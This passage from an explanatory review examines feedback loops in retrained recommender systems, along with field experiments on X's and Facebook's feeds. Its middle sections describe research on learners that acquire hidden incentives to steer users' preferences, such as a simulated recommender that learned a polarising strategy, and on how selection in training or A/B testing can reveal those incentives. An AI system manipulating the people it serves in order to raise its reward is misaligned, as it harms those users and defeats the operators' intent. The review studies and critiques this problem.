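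When the parameters change, the data shift by at most ε times that change, and the best-fit parameters then move by at most β/γ times the shift in the data. Each change in the parameters is therefore at most εβ/γ times the previous one, so the changes shrink toward zero if that factor is below 1. In the CTR example with squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance to the stable point halves each round, from 0.04 to 0.02 to 0.01. If the actual CTR were 0.02 plus 1.1 times the prediction, the estimates would be 0.02, 0.042, 0.066 and 0.093 in successive rounds, and would keep rising until they reached 100%.

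Retraining can fail to converge when outcomes react abruptly to predictions. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 whenever it is above. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. A traffic app that sent every driver to the road it predicted to be empty would have this problem. Rankers may come close to it, because a tiny change in score can swap the top two items and sharply change their click counts. Averaging over many users and items may smooth out these jumps.

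The theorem also has demanding conditions, and Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of them is missing. One condition is that the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, but the loss of a neural network such as X's transformer is not generally even convex. The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, so it leaves out users whose past viewing has changed them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review extensions to populations that change over time, where retraining still converges under a broader sensitivity condition. For a large commercial ranker, the theorem shows how retraining could settle but doesn't guarantee that it will.

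Perdomo and colleagues tested the condition with a real credit-scoring dataset but used a formula to simulate how loan applicants reacted. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the simulated applicants reacted weakly to the model and failed to settle when they reacted strongly.

A model at a stable point can also be a poor one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that the data at a stable point give no evidence against the model, even though a better one may exist. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can match outcomes perfectly and still explain none of the variation in them. In an extreme case, each video's CTR depends only on its prominence and always equals the model's prediction. A model that predicts 4% for every video is then correct every time, but its predictions can't be used to choose between videos.

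### When interests drift

Placement is not the only thing that can move a CTR. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled users whose interests change with what they see. Each user has an interest score μ for every item, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^−μ). A score of 0 gives a 50% chance, a score of 1 gives 73%, and a score of −1 gives 27%. When the recommender shows an item, its score rises by a small step δ if the user clicks and falls by δ if not. The average change per showing is

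δ × [P(click) − P(no click)].

With δ = 0.01 and a score of 1, the expected change in score is 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about +0.0046. At a score of 3 it is about +0.009, and at −1 it is about −0.0046. A mild liking or dislike therefore tends to grow stronger, and at an increasing rate.

Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate when they move arbitrarily far from where they began. In weak degeneracy, the scores eventually pass any limit but may come back, while in strong degeneracy they eventually stay beyond it. Strong degeneracy follows if the steps are bounded and the average drift at extreme scores points outwards by at least a fixed amount, which is true of the rule above when δ is positive. The condition for weak degeneracy is much easier to meet, requiring only some chance of a rise when the score is above a certain level and some chance of a fall when it is below. A score that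 wandered at random, whatever the user clicked, could meet it, so weak degeneracy alone is poor evidence of an echo chamber.

Jiang and colleagues drew each item's δ from between −0.01 and 0.01 in their experiments. They say that every score diverges, but their rule implies this only when δ is positive. If δ is negative, a click lowers the score, as when a user tires of a song, and the rule pulls the score back towards zero.

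In this model, the recommender mostly affects how fast interests degenerate. One recommender knows every score exactly and always shows the top five of 100 items. The user is likely to click those items, which raises their scores and keeps them in the top five. A less accurate recommender would sometimes show other items. In simulations of 5,000 steps, the exact recommender changed interests faster than two bandit methods, Thompson sampling and UCB (which favours items with few showings). Random recommendations changed them most slowly. All the recommenders except the random one soon narrowed to five items.

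Exploration slows the drift by spreading recommendations across more items. A recommender that picks five of 100 items at random shows each item one time in twenty, so each score moves at a twentieth of the speed. But all 100 scores move instead of five, so with equal steps, the approximation in the paper's appendix implies that the overall distance grows only about 4.5 times more slowly than when the same five items fill every list.

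A little noise made interests degenerate sooner. Without noise, the exact model kept showing the items that the user liked at the start, even if interest in other items could grow faster. Small random errors brought some of those items into the top five. Larger errors slowed the degeneration again.

Adding new items can also help prevent degeneration. With a fixed pool, a recommender must show at least one item an unlimited number of times. If the pool grows at least in proportion to time, the recommender can cap the number of times it shows any one item. In the simulations, slower growth was enough to stop degeneration under random recommendations and under UCB, which always tries unseen items first. Thompson sampling needed growth in proportion to time. The exact model still degenerated at every growth rate tested, because it kept recommending the items it ranked highest.

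The benefit of new items depends on what counts as an item. A video service gets new videos every minute but new topics much less often. If watching one football video raises interest in all football videos, adding a thousand new ones does little to limit the drift.

### Users who forget, resist or leave

Real users are less consistent than this rule. In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) added random noise to each user's interests to see whether inconsistency would break the loop. They prove that interests still grow without limit once the recommender has settled on a fixed set of items, because the noise averages out while the drift accumulates. In their simulations, stronger noise slowed the growth but didn't stop it.

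Forgetting does limit the growth. Suppose that at each step there is a probability *q* that an interest resets to a fresh starting value. Khritankov and Pilkevich show that the expected score then stays below

average step × (1/*q* − 1).

Their average step is 0.005. If users forget once in 100 steps, the limit is about 0.5, and a score of 0.5 means a 62% chance of a click. If they forget once in 1,000 steps, the limit is about 5, which means a chance of more than 99%. In theory, any forgetting prevents unlimited drift, but in practice it has to happen fairly often to matter. Khritankov and Pilkevich leave estimating these rates from real behaviour to future work.

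*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) studies a bandit that assumes users' tastes are fixed, when in fact they move towards whatever it recommends. This mismatch is common in practice. Under some conditions, the bandit still learns what the population prefers, but the less it explores, the more it can polarise users. Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about exploration using a different rule for how tastes change, so the result doesn't depend on one formula. Both models assume, however, that recommending something can increase users' interest in it.

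Users may also notice the drift and resist it. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates a user whose opinion starts at −1 while the platform keeps recommending content at +1. If the user clicks less after drifting too far, the opinion swings back and forth but ends each period close to where it started. This user does better than one who keeps clicking at a fixed rate, and the platform does worse. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) puts such users in a social network. Clicking less still limits the platform's direct influence, but their opinions continue to drift because their neighbours' opinions do. The final opinions are close to those in a comparison run where users never click, which suggests most of the remaining drift comes through other people.

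Some users leave, which changes the training data without changing anyone's taste. *Stay or Stray* (2026) models a majority group and a niche group whose rates of return change along with the recommender's parameters. If niche users get poor recommendations and visit less often, the next log contains fewer of their responses, and the retrained model may serve them even worse. Average accuracy could still rise because the remaining users are easier to predict. This is a selection effect like those in click logs, except that it removes users instead of items.

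### Do retrained recommenders make users more alike?

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes to study the effects of retraining on six recommenders. Four used familiar methods: overall popularity, matching items to a user's profile, the choices of friends, and matrix factorisation, which infers hidden traits of users and items from past choices. The other two were benchmarks: one recommended items at random, and the other used the exact usefulness of each item to each user.

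Each user chose one item per step, weighing its apparent value against its position in the list. An item in tenth place had to look about 6.3 times as valuable as the top item to be chosen over it. In one version of the experiment, the recommenders trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for another 50. In the other, they started after ten steps and retrained at every step for the remaining 90.

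Chaney and colleagues measured the similarity between two users as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number at least one had chosen. If two users choose 50 items each and have 20 in common, their similarity is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. Some similarity is desirable, since people with the same tastes should often choose the same things. The researchers therefore tested whether users became more alike than under the recommender that knew their tastes.

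When the model was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal, and the excess grew with each cycle without a matching gain in usefulness. Across the whole population, popularity rankings increased similarity the most, and matching by profile increased it the least. Users who got less value from their choices tended to be more like their nearest neighbour. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for past recommendations, as inverse propensity weighting does for position, made users less alike and raised the value they got.

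Because the simulated users' tastes were fixed, the experiment shows that retraining can narrow behaviour through exposure alone. The result on usefulness is weaker evidence about real services, because the users already knew, on average, 98% of the value of each item, which left little for a recommender to reveal. They also had to choose something at every step and could not leave. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool for recommender research, reimplements the experiment so that other researchers can vary such assumptions.

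### From simulated users to real logs

Most of these results come from simulated users who follow a formula, so they show what could happen under stated assumptions. Some recent work uses real logs, though often only as a starting point. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts with purchase histories volunteered by Amazon customers, which covered 2,191 people and 1,561 product categories after filtering. In the simulation, each user accepted a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise chose according to a formula, and the recommender retrained periodically on the results.

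Individuals' purchases became more diverse, while purchases overall concentrated on fewer products. Whether users became more alike depended on the recommender. However, the measure of individual diversity records only how evenly someone's purchases are spread over the items they bought, so someone who buys two items equally often scores the same as someone who buys fifty equally often.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, added listening records from the music service Last.fm and tracked diversity over time. Users who accepted more recommendations still tended to end up with more diverse choices, but at any fixed acceptance rate, individual diversity fell over time with every recommender tested. For example, suppose diversity falls from 0.60 to 0.50 when users accept few recommendations and from 0.70 to 0.58 when they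 accept many. Someone who compared only the final values would conclude that recommendations increase diversity, although it fell in both cases.

It is unclear whether the recommender causes the fall in diversity. The 2026 paper finds that the acceptance rate mainly affects the level of diversity, not its long-term trend. If users who mostly ignore recommendations narrow their choices at a similar pace, part of the cause may be the formula for independent choices. That formula draws 40% of the options from items popular with everyone and 40% from the user's own past favourites, and updates both as the simulation runs. A run in which nobody accepted recommendations would show how much narrowing the formula produces by itself.

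It is harder to estimate users' responses from data than to assume them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) does this for Netflix by fitting a model of what people choose to watch. It uses random variation in the recommendations, some of it introduced on purpose, to separate the effect of a recommendation from the viewer's own taste. The model summarises each viewer's history as a current state of preference. Estimates like these could replace the invented choice rules in simulations. However, evidence that a recommendation affects what someone watches now does not show that it changes their later tastes.

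Ordinary logs often lack the information needed to tell what happens when a model retrains on behaviour it influenced. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalised news app, used 95,143 logged recommendation items along with users' clicks and stated preferences. The app stored only the latest version of each user's preferences, so the auditors had no full record of how those preferences had changed. The logs recorded which articles the system had recommended, but not whether they had appeared on the screen.

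## When a recommender learns to change its users

A recommender can change people's tastes even when nothing in its training rewards the change. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, a recommender that shows users their favourite items makes them like those items more. The extra liking is a by-product, since the recommender would make the same first choice if tastes never moved. Such by-products may shift tastes in any direction. But training can also reward a recommendation for the change it causes, such as turning an indifferent viewer into one who clicks often, and a rewarded change tends to grow as the learner improves.

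*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the broader phenomenon. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. A recommender can cause it by changing who uses the service or what a given user clicks. The shift isn't always bad. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to prevent crashes, and doing so changes the data it later receives.

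### Russell's claim and a two-step example

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of the stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible*. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him on how an algorithm maximises clicks: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. In the New Statesman, he says that social media algorithms have already learned to change users' preferences in this way.

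Predictable users help a click-maximising ranker when it has to choose between items. If someone wants either football or politics each day, with equal probability, a ranker that can show only one will get a click half the time. If the same person comes to want politics every day, it will get a click every time. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a user who never clicks is also perfectly predictable.

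Whether a learner would bring about such a change depends on what its training counts. Suppose a user visits twice and the system shows one item per visit. The user clicks item X with probability 0.5 on either visit. The user clicks item Y with probability 0.4 at first, but 0.9 after one exposure. A myopic learner, which counts only the immediate click, picks X both times and gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 expected clicks. A farsighted learner adds up both visits and picks Y, for 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. It gives up a tenth of a click now for a user who clicks more later. With a discount factor γ, Y wins if

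0.4 + 0.9γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ,

which holds for any γ above 0.25.

Russell's claim fits the farsighted learner. An ordinary click predictor is myopic, so its training never favours showing Y on the first visit. But if exploration happens to show Y once, the user's chance of clicking it rises to 0.9, and a myopic ranker that has learned this pattern from the logs will show Y from then on. The user changes in the same way in both cases, so evidence that a feed changes people doesn't show whether its training rewarded the change.

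According to the forum post, a sophisticated enough system would do what Russell describes, but current ones probably don't. Changing people is hard, and any gain from it may be tiny next to the gain from showing them what they already like. The post also distinguishes changes in people's tastes from changes in what they know. Someone who discovers a new channel may click its later videos without any change in what they want. A reply notes that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning for its notifications, which suggests at least some short-term planning, though a myopic bandit might have done as well.

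### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, whether or not the learner wants anything. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In the two-step example, if performance means clicks over both visits, the incentive to show Y is present for both learners, but hidden from the myopic one and revealed to the farsighted one. A farsighted learner with too little data might still not pursue it.

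They built two simple "unit tests" to find which training methods reveal such incentives. In the first, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error in the current round. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next round and is trivial to predict. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives a total expected squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises that number's error to about 1.25 but removes the first number's error from the next round on, so the total falls to about 1.25.

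Ordinary gradient training passes this test by keeping the second prediction close to zero. It calculates how the current error would change with the current prediction, and that slope always pulls the second prediction back towards zero. The calculation doesn't include the reduction in the next round's error.

Population-based training trains many copies of a learner in parallel and, at fixed intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This selection step forms an outer loop around the ordinary training, or inner loop. The method can fail because the selection step compares results without regard to how a copy achieved them. If one copy happens to predict more than 0.5 for the second number, its later errors are lower, so the outer loop may duplicate it.

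The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A myopic learner should therefore defect every time, earning −0.5 per round, even though steady cooperation would earn 0. Cooperating fails the test because it shows that a supposedly myopic learner is responding to later effects. Reinforcement learning with γ set to zero passed. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, learners often failed, especially in large populations with short intervals between selection steps.

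Some learners failed even when selection followed every round, so a longer horizon can't fully explain the failures. The researchers suggest that selection also responds to a correlation between a learner's choices in successive rounds. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so cooperators tend to collect the better rewards. A learner that switches to defection earns 0.5 once and −0.5 from then on, which puts it below the steady cooperators.

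Two control experiments support this account. The first used a different outer loop that could only optimise over a longer period, and learners cooperated only when the interval exceeded one round. In the second, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed in 10 of 30 runs with the discount factor γ set to zero and no outer loop. It mostly repeated its last move, so it compared the −0.5 from repeated defection with the 0 from repeated cooperation. This happened only from a starting point that the researchers had chosen to produce it, and otherwise the learner always came to defect. Still, the result shows that setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

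### A simulated news service and a remedy that failed

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article always increased that user type's interest in its topic. Users also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would select. The researchers compared 20 of these networks with and without population-based selection for accuracy every ten steps.

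Selection made accuracy rise faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests shift faster, and interests moved further overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated. Selection increased the shift among learners with accuracy above 60% and reduced it among those below that level.

Recommendations always change users in the simulation, so it can only show that selection may strengthen the effect. The simulation also measures accuracy, which doesn't fall when hard-to-predict people leave, even though an operator loses their clicks. Suppose 50 users click 10% of what they see and another 50 click 2%, for an average of 6%. If half of the second group leaves, the average rises to 7.3% although total clicks fall. An operator that judges a feed by total use has less reason to keep a version that drives people away.

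The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner gives up reward early, the next one gets the benefit. In the two-step example, one learner would show Y for 0.4 clicks and another would get the 0.9. Swapping brought the results of both unit tests close to those of ordinary training, though up to 20% cooperation remained in small populations with very frequent selection.

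In the news simulation, swapping did not significantly change the speed or size of the shifts under population-based training. Without that training, swapping mainly slowed learning. The researchers' explanation is that the copies become less alike as their users change, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another. Real groups of users also differ, so this failure is a serious problem for practical use.

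### Paths from recommendation to reward

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) look for these incentives in a causal diagram instead of in a learner's behaviour. In the diagram for a content recommender, one arrow runs from the posts it shows to the user's opinions, and another from those opinions to clicks, which are the reward. They prove that a diagram allows an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable exactly when a path runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. Opinions lie on such a path, so a recommender optimised for clicks may gain by influencing them.

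Their redesign removes the second arrow. A separate model estimates how likely the original user, unaffected by earlier posts, would be to click, and the recommender is rewarded for these predicted clicks instead of real ones. In the two-step example, Y's reward would be 0.4 on each visit, for a total of 0.8, which is less than X's 1.0. The posts could still change opinions as a side effect, but this would not increase the recommender's reward. The model must exclude the influence of earlier posts, but ordinary click logs include it.

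Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and that the analyst has to know the causal arrows beforehand. The results also concern optimal policies, and a real recommender may be far from optimal.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply this method to recommenders that optimise long-term engagement. They call user tampering "learnable" if influencing the user's preferences could raise expected reward. They say a system "exploits" user tampering if its policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect later preferences.

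The definition of exploiting is broader than the idea behind it, because it includes a ranker that only follows a change that has already happened. A myopic ranker shows Y to someone who has already seen it, because that person now clicks on it 90% of the time. In a world without influence, that person would click on Y 40% of the time and the ranker would show X. The definition counts the ranker as exploiting the user because the two policies differ. A better test is the choice for someone who has never seen Y, since only the farsighted learner's choice then depends on its influence.

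In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a learner has 30 chances to recommend a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source to one of five kinds of user. A "strong left" user clicks left-wing posts 40% of the time and the others 10%. Posts from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click their own side's posts later, up to a limit of 75%. This rule is loosely based on research that found that exposure to opposing views had a polarising effect.

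With a left-wing user, the learned policy first tests the user's tastes with centrist and left-wing posts. In roughly the second quarter it shows mainly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicks, and in the second half it returns to left-wing posts, which the user now clicks more often. It does the reverse for right-wing users, and it follows the initial tastes of centrists, whom it cannot polarise. It used the same strategy on kinds of user that were absent from training. Showing a left-wing user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses about 0.3 clicks, so with 15 posts to come, it increases total clicks if it raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than 0.02.

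A much simpler policy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first ten steps and then staying with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy even though a safer one did nearly as well. An operator in this simulated world would therefore give up little reward by choosing the safer policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that the simulation is highly abstract, and its polarising effect is an assumption.

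They also doubt that operators can easily fix the problem by rewarding clicks predicted from a fixed model of the user, as in the redesign above. If someone becomes interested in politics on their own, a recommender that follows the old model will keep showing them too little political content. A better model would have to separate changes that the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

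### Estimating a change before it happens

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a neural network on past lists of recommendations and users' choices from them. The network infers each user's current preferences and predicts the next choice. By feeding its simulated choices back in, they can estimate how preferences would develop under a recommender that no one has yet deployed.

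They then compare that development with "safe shifts", changes they're willing to trust. One crude standard for a safe shift is no change at all. Another, which they call natural preference shifts, is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random. Neither standard defines a good change, and either could penalise a recommender for helping someone discover music they come to love.

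The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. They scored the items users chose three times, against the users' preferences at the time, their starting preferences, and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. Penalised training maximises the sum of the three scores.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
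|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Farsighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Farsighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised farsighted recommender got the most engagement, but users ended up choosing items that would have had no value to them at the start. The myopic one moved users in the same direction, though less far. The penalised totals are less impressive than they look, because penalised training maximised the total. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but with the penalty the farsighted recommender's engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which few operators would accept without pressure.

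In practice an operator can't look up users' true preferences and would have to rely on the learned model. The model ranked the policies correctly, but its estimates were least reliable for the worst policy, where an operator would most need a warning. That policy was a farsighted recommender trained without a penalty on simulated users from the learned model. The model estimated its total at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. The estimate for the penalised version was much closer, at 15.15 compared with a true figure of 15.52.

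The simulation also favours Russell's hypothesis by design. Its users choose less randomly in certain regions of taste, so the recommender does better by steering them there. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that this may not happen in real settings. In 2022 they wrote that no one had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

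### How far ahead deployed recommenders look

YouTube has published the most about farsighted recommendation. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) calls the site's existing policy myopic and describes a live test of a policy that maximised engagement over a capped number of days. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews another YouTube system, which used the REINFORCE method. In its live tests, watch time changed by less than 1%, and the new component did not replace the whole recommender.

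Farsighted training later reached YouTube's main ranking stage. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, report that the company launched such a system on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and in Shorts. Other models still predict immediate responses such as clicks and watch time. A small network, with on the order of 10,000 parameters, combines these predictions and orders the videos by

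[P(click) ÷ (P(click) + P(leave))] × lift.

The probabilities apply when the user looks at the video, and "leave" means abandoning the list. Lift is the expected future reward if the user clicks the video minus the expected future reward if they leave. The reward measures how satisfied users are with what they watch. Suppose video A has a 10% chance each of a click and of the user leaving, and a lift of 2. Its score is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) × 2 = 1. Video B has a 5% chance of a click, a 1% chance that the user leaves, and a lift of 1.5, so its score is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) × 1.5 = 1.25. B ranks higher, although A is more likely to get a click and has a larger lift.

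The first version improved YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. Adding the chance that a user would leave improved it by a further 0.66%. These are small percentages on a very large service, and the A/B tests behind them lasted weeks. The tests measured satisfaction, so they don't show whether people found more videos that suited them or came to like different ones.

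The design also limits what the system can learn. It trains on users' activity from the past few days, so it probably gives a video no credit for changing a user's taste if the reward comes months later. Wu and colleagues also assume that future reward depends only on the video the user clicks. The polarising strategy in the tampering simulation relied on posts that users mostly ignored. YouTube's formula has no term for the later benefit of showing an ignored video, so the system should not learn that strategy. It could still learn to favour videos that change the users who click them.

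*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a Spotify system that supplements a score for the chance of a brief engagement with a "stickiness" score, which forecasts how strong a user's listening habit with a show, album or playlist will become. The developers hypothesise that recommendations satisfy people in the long run by helping such habits form, so a change in the user's behaviour is part of the intended result. Optimising for a change isn't the same as manipulation, because the user may want a weekly habit of listening to a good podcast.

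Designers can also build a long-term goal into the reward for an immediate response. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a system on a real short-video platform. The weights it puts on likes, shares and viewing time are based on a study of how each relates to the time users later spend in the app.

More recent papers often use a shorter horizon. *RecoMind* (2025) starts from an existing myopic model, trains it further to optimise satisfaction within a session, and reports higher engagement in a live test on a video streaming platform. It also notes that moving a large system to reinforcement learning is costly and risky, which may make operators hesitate. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also optimises the total reward of a session.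 Its method outperformed supervised ones in estimates from logged data, which are weaker evidence than a live test. Both systems can credit a recommendation for keeping someone interested for the rest of the session, but not for changing what they want a month later.

X's published ranker has an even shorter horizon, since its new reading-time model still predicts only the response to the current post. *Impatient Bandits* says that recommenders are often optimised for short-term measures. The public record therefore shows some deployed systems with horizons of a session, several days or longer, alongside many myopic ones. It doesn't show any system deliberately making people's views more extreme.

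### A/B tests as an outer loop

Even a myopic ranker may be part of a process that optimizes for long-term outcomes if its operator keeps choosing between versions. YouTube previously used a fixed formula, which it tuned by automated search. In the current system, Wu and colleagues still use live experiments to set some reward weights and decide what to launch. This resembles population-based training, which runs several versions side by side and keeps the best.

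Such testing could select for versions that change users, although this is an inference rather than a finding about any company. The two-step example shows how it might happen. Suppose one version always shows X and another always shows Y, and the operator assigns each to half of the users. After one visit, the X version leads by 0.5 clicks to 0.4. After two visits, the Y version leads by 1.3 to 1.0, and the operator launches it. Neither version needs to plan ahead, because the length of the test determines how many visits count in the comparison.

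The effect may be weaker in real recommenders than in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues. Their outer loop compared as many as 1,000 learners, at intervals as short as one step, and copied the learned parameters directly. They note that the outer loop has less control when it tunes only a few settings. A company that tests a handful of versions for weeks has far fewer chances to find one that benefits from changing its users, and noise may hide small gains. Staff can also reject a winning version because they dislike how it won.

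How an operator assigns people to versions in a test also matters. If each person stays with one version, that version gets credit for any lasting change it causes. If the operator draws a version at random for every page view, as Bing did when it varied its reserve prices, all the versions share the benefit of a changed user, much as in context swapping. Such a test would hide most of the incentive to change users, but it would also hide lasting harm to them, which is one reason to keep people in the same group for months.

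## What experiments on live social media feeds have found

Outside researchers can test whether a feed changes people without the operator's help, by paying users to keep to a randomly chosen setting or to install a browser extension that rearranges the feed. Some of these experiments have found political effects where earlier ones found none. The difference seems partly due to what users had seen before the experiment began.

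### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between a feed ranked by its algorithm and a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

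Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The study compares those who switched feeds with those who stayed, separately for the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic one. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
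|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column, and none in the last, are statistically significant. Gauthier and colleagues also combined the questions on policy and current events into one index. On that index, switching the algorithm on moved opinion in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved opinion by 0.02, and the reported P value implies a margin of error of about 0.04 either way. If switching it off undid the effect of switching it on, the second figure would be close to −0.12, far outside that margin.

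Neither switch significantly affected partisanship or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. People did change their views on some current issues. These changes seem to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### How followed accounts carry the effect forward

Some participants also installed an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher in the algorithmic feed. News organisations accounted for 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% in the chronological one, and political activists accounted for 27.3%, compared with 21.5%.

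Users then followed some of the accounts that the algorithm had shown them. To isolate the effect of these follows, Gauthier and colleagues examined all participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, whichever feed they had been using. A chronological feed contains only posts from followed accounts, so the algorithm can affect it only by changing whom people follow. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for those who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for those who had not. That is a 60% increase, though the confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

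This feedback loop needs no retraining. The algorithm shows a user an activist's post, the user follows the activist, and the activist's later posts join the pool from which X assembles that user's feed. If the user likes those posts, the likes are added to the user's history, which is also an input to the ranker. The follow is therefore an auto-induced distributional shift, a change in the algorithm's inputs caused by its own output. The ranker that X published in 2026 raises a post's score for a predicted follow, so it promotes posts likely to cause this lasting change, although it predicts only the immediate response.

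The loop could also explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. People who have used the algorithm for years still follow accounts it introduced them to, so they keep reading those accounts in the chronological feed.

The asymmetry might instead reflect differences between the two groups of users. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people on the chronological feed had mostly chosen it, and they were older and more often college-educated. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, might make some people both choose the chronological feed and react differently to the algorithm. They also measured opinions and follows at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much of the change in opinion resulted from the new follows.

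### The Facebook and Instagram experiment of 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the switch substantially changed the political content those users saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

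The experiment only switched the algorithm off for people who already had years of follows, friends and group memberships, so it is weaker evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence than many people took it to be. Switching the algorithm off on X also had almost no effect. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether fit this reading, since leaving cuts off the followed accounts as well as the ranking. Leaving reduced polarisation in a 2018 experiment and self-reported net votes for Trump in a 2020 one, although the effect on votes missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

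Nobody has published the matching experiment for Facebook, in which people who have never used the algorithm start using it, and enough such people would now be hard to find. The X result makes the null result from Facebook less reassuring, but it doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had an effect, because X in 2023 had a more political audience and its algorithm promoted one side's posts to both sides.

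### Replies to posts that people dislike

A follow usually means someone wants to see more of an account, but a reply is harder to interpret because people often reply to posts that annoy them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied how this affects a feed. In September and October 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 US users of X and asked the users how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, security, caring for others and protecting nature. A language model then labelled the values each post expressed.

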